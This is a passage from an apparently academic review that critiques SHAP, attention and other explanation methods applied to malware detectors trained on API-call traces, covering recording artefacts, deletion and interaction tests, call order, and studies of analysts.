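The SHAP results come from the text version, but Qu and colleagues do not say which of the three networks they explained. For each type of program, they added up each token's absolute SHAP values and listed the ten tokens with the largest totals. The table gives the first five tokens on each list and any others among the ten that relate to time.

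| Type | First five tokens | Timing tokens in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | `hkey`, `lpsubkey`, `regopenkeyexw`, `local`, `machine` | none |
| Banking malware | `modulehandle`, `0`, `ldrgetprocedureaddress`, `ordinal`, `functionaddress` | none |
| Coin miner | `kernel32`, `disableusermodecallbackfilter`, `dll`, `getnumberofconsoleinputevents`, `modulehandle` | `getsystemtimeasfiletime` |
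| Keylogger | `functionaddress`, `regqueryvalueexw`, `ordinal`, `ntdelayexecution`, `modulehandle` | `ntdelayexecution`, `milliseconds` |
| Password stealer | `disableusermodecallbackfilter`, the token for rare words, `modulehandle`, `dll`, `oleaut32` | `getsystemtimeasfiletime`, `milliseconds` |
| Remote-access trojan | `disableusermodecallbackfilter`, `getsystemtimeasfiletime`, `dll`, `modulehandle`, `0` | all three |
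| Other trojan | `disableusermodecallbackfilter`, `0x00006000`, `dll`, `getsystemtimeasfiletime`, `oleaut32` | `getsystemtimeasfiletime`, `milliseconds` |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on handles and memory addresses, which change from one execution to the next. The lists support this only in part. `modulehandle` and `functionaddress` are argument names, and in the sample report they accompany a call to `LdrGetProcedureAddress`. These names stay the same whatever addresses the call involves. The few hexadecimal values on the lists, such as 0x00000000 and 0xffffffff, look like constants. The network may therefore have learned mainly that a program looked up many library functions, a behavior that would not change between executions.

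The version with separate codes also keeps little of an address. It replaces each address $v$ with $\log(|v|+1)$, so the two addresses in the sample report, 0x76520000 and 0x76563464, both become 21.41. It mostly preserves which arguments occurred, in which part of memory and how often. Qu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.512 between the address features and the program types overall, compared with 0.400 for call names. But the correlation could be just as high for a network that ignored addresses and used something that usually accompanies them.

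Adding up absolute SHAP values favours frequent tokens. A token with a value of 0.001 at each of 300 positions totals 0.30 and ranks above a token that contributes 0.20 once. The total also hides the direction of the effect. `milliseconds` is among the top ten tokens for remote-access trojans, but the list does not show whether delays raised or lowered the score for that type. Qu and colleagues interpret the timing tokens as a sign that malware waits to avoid detection, which is plausible, but benign programs also wait.

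In a separate experiment, the text version did worse with any kind of argument added than with the call names alone. Many of the top SHAP tokens are argument names, so they strongly influenced a network that would have classified better without them. The SHAP values may still be faithful, because a network can rely on unhelpful input.

The attention maps come from the Transformer and cover a single trojan. With separate codes, the largest weights were at positions 9 to 13 and 92 to 98. These calls included `NtQueryValueKey`, which read a registry setting named `DisableUserModeCallbackFilter`, and two calls that look up libraries and functions. With the text version, the largest weights were on `GetSystemTimeAsFileTime`, `NtDelayExecution` and a registry handle. Qu and colleagues argue that the first map captures the trojan's core behaviour, such as installing hooks to record user activity,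 and that the second shows only superficial tricks against analysis. However, none of the calls they name for the first map installs a hook.

They did not test the faithfulness of the SHAP values or the attention maps, and none of the explanations they present is clearly of the LSTM.

There is good reason to check whether the registry setting is an artefact of how the traces were recorded. The query appears at positions 9 to 13, early enough that it could come from the routine Windows runs when it starts any program. The setting is among the top ten tokens for four types of malware, but not for benign programs or keyloggers, the two groups that include samples the team recorded itself. The malware reports in the original collection came from Avast, and a different Windows installation or recorder version could make such a query appear in one set and not the other. However, the setting is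 also missing from the list for banking malware, which does not fit this pattern.

### Hexadecimal values in another detector

In *Nebula*, Trizna, Biggio and colleagues (2023) found even more hexadecimal values when they explained a Transformer that reads API calls and their arguments, along with file, registry and network activity. They trained it on reports from January 2022 and tested it on reports from April 2022, all produced by Speakeasy, a Windows emulator. At one false alarm per 1,000 benign programs, it caught 57% of the malware, compared with 42.5% for Neurlux, which combines convolutions, an LSTM and attention.

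Integrated gradients were applied to 1,000 reports per class, with an empty report as the baseline. For benign programs, eight of the ten highest-scoring tokens were hexadecimal values. For malware in general, the library name `advapi32` scored 1.00 and `readfile` scored 0.65, while no other token exceeded 0.07.

The hexadecimal values have different meanings. `0xcf0000`, the top token for coin miners, droppers and remote-access trojans, is the code for a standard window style, though it looks like an address. A program passes it to Windows when it opens a window, so it is the same on every computer. Other values, such as `0x406018`, lie just above `0x400000`, the usual load address of older Windows programs. If the emulator always loads a program there, the value will be the same in every run and may identify a particular build. The network could then recognise copies of a known program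 in the emulator but miss them on a computer that randomises addresses. An analyst therefore has to look up the argument before deciding whether a hexadecimal value is an artefact.

An experiment that used no explanation method gives better evidence of artefacts. When Trizna and colleagues trained the network on complete reports, F1 was 0.99 on reports from the training period but 0.73 to 0.75 on reports from three months later. When they kept only the selected fields and replaced items such as file hashes and internet addresses with general placeholders, F1 on the later reports was about 0.91. They attribute the drop to values specific to one execution. The comparison changed many fields at once, so it does not show which ones caused the drop.

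The attention maps cover a trojan called Urelas. Attention and integrated gradients both highlighted words related to files, such as "windows", "temp" and "read". Trizna and colleagues checked by hand that the two methods agreed, but reported no measure of agreement and no deletion test. They also searched all the layers and attention heads for the strongest deviations, which makes it easier to find an attention map that matches the integrated gradients.

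### Artefacts that new recordings confirmed

*Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, by Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues, contains the most convincing use of explanations on recorded behaviour. They trained a simpler model, a random forest, on how often each type of Windows event occurred and explained it with TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees. When an explanation looked suspicious, they checked the data and recorded the programs again.

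Their first collection had 700 malicious and 699 benign programs, and the model was 100% accurate. SHAP showed that the benign predictions depended on counts of zero for every file and registry event. Benign programs do open files, so the zeros could not be right. Windows had generated events faster than the recorder could save them, and new events had overwritten old ones. After the team changed the recorder and collected the benign logs again, the model reached 99.6% accuracy with eleven features. Some of that accuracy may still come from the recording environment, because the malware ran in a virtual machine and the benign programs ran on ordinary computers.

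The second collection had 148 malicious and 148 benign scripts for PowerShell, a Windows command language. Accuracy was again 100%, and the explanations pointed to four file operations that were frequent in benign logs and rare in malicious ones. One of them, a request for extra information about a file, occurred 78.9 times on average in benign logs and 1.5 times in malicious ones. This large difference came from the recording environment, not the scripts. When the team recorded all the scripts in the same environments, the averages were 4.4 for benign logs and 6.4 for malicious ones, and accuracy fell to 85%.

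SHAP also helped Gwak and colleagues find doubtful labels. One script labelled malicious only printed the sentence "My voice is my passport, verify me." Another cleared the computer's event logs, which an administrator might also do.

A table of average counts per class could have revealed the same problems, and Gwak and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can find some of them. SHAP's advantage was that it singled out the few features worth checking. The model had at most 71 features and ignored the order of calls, so the work does not show how well SHAP would do this for an LSTM that reads 1,000 calls.

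### An artefact, a wrong explanation or a combination of calls

If an explanation of an alarm ranks `NtDelayExecution` first, the explanation may be correct and the detector may have learned an artefact. The explanation may also be wrong, or the delay may matter only in combination with another call. An analyst can test for each of these possibilities.

A deletion test can show whether the explanation is wrong. It compares how much the classifier's score falls when the ten highest-ranked calls are removed with how much it falls when ten random, about equally common calls are removed. If removing the highest-ranked calls lowers the score no more than removing the random ones, and a second way of removing calls gives the same result, the list does not explain the alarm.

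If the deletion test supports the explanation, developers can next check whether the detector has learned an artefact. They can run benign programs in the sandbox that recorded the malware, and malware in the sandbox that recorded the benign programs. If the score depends more on the sandbox than on the program, the detector has learned an artefact. If the original sandbox is no longer available, they can retrain the detector without the suspected call or argument and test both versions on newer traces. If the old version was better only on traces like those in its training data, the suspected call or argument was probably an artefact.

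A quick check for `DisableUserModeCallbackFilter` would be to count the benign and malicious traces that contain the query and note where it occurs in each. If nearly every malicious trace from Avast contains it at about the same early position, and almost no trace from the other sandbox does, the query is probably an artefact.

Finding a combination requires removing calls separately and together. For two calls $a$ and $b$ in trace $x$, the joint effect is

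$$I_{ab} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus a}) - f(x_{\setminus b}) + f(x_{\setminus ab}).$$

In the toy classifier this is $0.90 - 0.30 - 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50$, the part of the score that appears only when the program both waits and writes to the registry. If either call alone were enough for a score of 0.90, the result would be $0.90 - 0.90 - 0.90 + 0.10 = -0.80$. A positive value means that the calls reinforce each other, a negative value means that they can substitute for each other, and zero means that their effects are additive.

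This calculation should use the raw score $s$ instead of the probability. Suppose the raw score is −4 without either call and each call adds 2. The two effects simply add in the raw score, but the probabilities are 0.018 with neither call, 0.119 with one and 0.500 with both, which would give a false joint effect of 0.28.

Testing every pair among the top 20 calls takes 211 runs of the detector, including the full trace and the single deletions. Testing every pair in a trace of 1,000 calls would take about half a million. Testing pairs can also miss interactions among larger groups. If any one of three calls is enough for the alarm, removing two of them changes nothing, so $I_{ab}$ is zero for every pair.

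### Whether the order of calls matters

A list of single calls also leaves out their order, which doesn't matter if the detector ignores order. This may be true of some detectors, since Merilehto's random forest did slightly better with counts of single calls than with counts of consecutive pairs, and much better than with triples. Combining all three gave an F1 of 0.853, compared with 0.872 for single calls alone.

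However, the pair counts contain almost everything in the single counts, because summing the pairs that begin with a given call gives the number of times it occurred, not counting the last call in the trace. The lower score for pairs must therefore come largely from how the random forest handled 2,540 pairs instead of 59 single calls. The problem was worse with 5,483 triples, many of them rare. On shorter traces, where totals are less informative, pairs did slightly better than single calls, scoring 0.772 against 0.755 on the first 100 calls. Even triples don't record that a program wrote to a file it had opened hundreds of calls earlier.

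Results from neural networks are just as indirect. Qu and colleagues' CNN did better than their LSTM, which they attribute to patterns among neighbouring calls, but the networks differ in many other ways. Trizna and colleagues excluded models that need a sequence from their tests on the Avast-CTU dataset because they considered the data only a summary of events. *BEACON* (2025), which also studies this dataset, describes the dataset's full reports as including API calls. That would explain how Qu and colleagues could extract sequences.

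Developers can measure the effect of order on their own detector by shuffling the calls in each trace. If the score changes little, the detector hardly uses order. If it changes a lot, the cause may be the lost order or the unfamiliar input, so they would also need to train a new detector on shuffled traces. The difference in accuracy between the original and the new detector shows how much order helps with the task. Shuffling only within blocks of 10 or 100 calls would show whether short or long sequences matter.

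Attributions can show that a detector uses more than call counts. If it only counted calls, two calls with the same name and arguments would be interchangeable, so the symmetry axiom would give them the same Shapley value. A difference larger than the variation between repeated runs therefore shows that position or context matters, but not which order the detector responds to.

Suppose the toy classifier is changed to return 0.90 only if the delay comes before the registry write, and 0.40 if the write comes first. The recorded trace has the delay first. Removing calls never rearranges the others, so each altered trace gets the same score from this classifier as from the original, which ignores order. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP therefore give the same attributions for both classifiers. Layer-wise relevance propagation and attention might give different numbers for the two, but neither would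 show that the delay has to come first.

Swapping the two calls does reveal the difference, because the original classifier still returns 0.90 while the new one returns 0.40. On a real trace, an analyst should swap only calls that do not depend on each other. Moving a write before the call that opens its file, for example, would create another trace that no program could produce.

### Import lists and written descriptions

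Some recent work on "API sequences" uses lists extracted from files rather than recordings of what the programs did. *Delphi Scanner* uses the functions a file imports, in the order the file lists them. Its CNN, GRU, LSTM, Transformer and combined CNN-LSTM all had accuracies between 94.8% and 95.4%. Explanations of these networks would concern imports rather than calls the program made.

Delphi Scanner uses rules separate from its classifier to assign imports to categories such as "process injection". These rules produce the interpretation it displays but don't affect the verdict, so the interpretation doesn't explain the classifier. A single import of `IsDebuggerPresent` is enough for a warning about anti-debugging. In the MalDetConv example, the same function counted towards "benign", according to LIME. A user who took Delphi Scanner's warning as the reason for an alarm could therefore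 be wrong even about whether the function counted for or against the alarm.

In *A hybrid CNN-GRU model with XAI-Driven interpretability using LIME and SHAP*, Vuran Sarı and Acı (2025) applied SHAP and LIME to a network with a recurrent layer (a GRU), but its input was a table of word counts from imported functions and libraries. The GRU received no call order, so the explanations can't show how call order affects the classification. They expanded 2,000 files to 8,000 by copying some at random. If they did this before separating training and test data, the same file could appear in both, which would make the reported accuracy of 99.37% too high.

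*MOLOT System Card* (2026) describes a Transformer for static analysis that reads activities extracted from source code, such as file access or process creation. It applies SHAP to whole activities instead of single words. Doing the same with sandbox reports could help by keeping each call together with its arguments, so SHAP would no longer divide credit among `LdrGetProcedureAddress`, `modulehandle` and `functionaddress`. MOLOT subtracts an activity's SHAP value for "benign" from its value for "malicious". If these are values for two probabilities that sum to one, the subtraction only doubles the value for "malicious".

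Language models can also write explanations that have little to do with the classifier. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) describes a system that uses decision trees to classify programs by their recorded behaviour. A language model then receives the verdict, the confidence score and a summary of the behaviour, and is prompted to list the three most suspicious indicators. The prompt restricts it to the observed behaviour, which reduces the risk of invented events. But the language model receives no attributions, so it cannot determine which events led to the verdict. Its report may help an analyst understand the program, but it is not evidence of how the classifier works.

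### Whether explanations help analysts

There is no good evidence yet that attributions on API-call traces help malware analysts work faster or make better decisions. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, knew of no systematic user study of explainable malware detection. The only expert evaluation they found, by Bhusal and colleagues, had one participant and concerned malicious PDF files and a non-recurrent network. SHAP highlighted the feature `author_dot`, which interested the expert because they had never thought of it as a sign of malware. This reaction does not show whether the feature was a useful discovery or an artefact.

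For *TraceRAG* (2025), specialists from Google's Android security team rated reports that a language model had written about suspected malware. The section on basic app information had the highest average usefulness rating, 4.83. These ratings apply to written reports rather than attributions, and they do not measure whether the specialists reached better verdicts. *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2025) tests explanations computationally and leaves expert studies to future work.

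*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment on security alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Each participant saw four alerts in each of four explanation styles, and the order of the styles varied between participants. The experiment measured accuracy, time, mental effort and trust, which are the right outcomes for an analyst's work. But the alerts consisted of items such as network addresses, related events and risk scores. Checking a ranked list of calls against a long trace is a different task, so the results may not apply to it.

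Explanations can also do harm. Li and Gadyatskaya describe an experiment on diabetes management in which explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, without improving their performance. A study with malware analysts should therefore include false alarms and missed malware. It should also compare how analysts perform with the detector's real attributions, with no explanation, and with a convincing list of calls taken from a different alarm. If they did equally well with the real attributions and the list from the other alarm, any benefit would not come from the information the attributions give about the detector.
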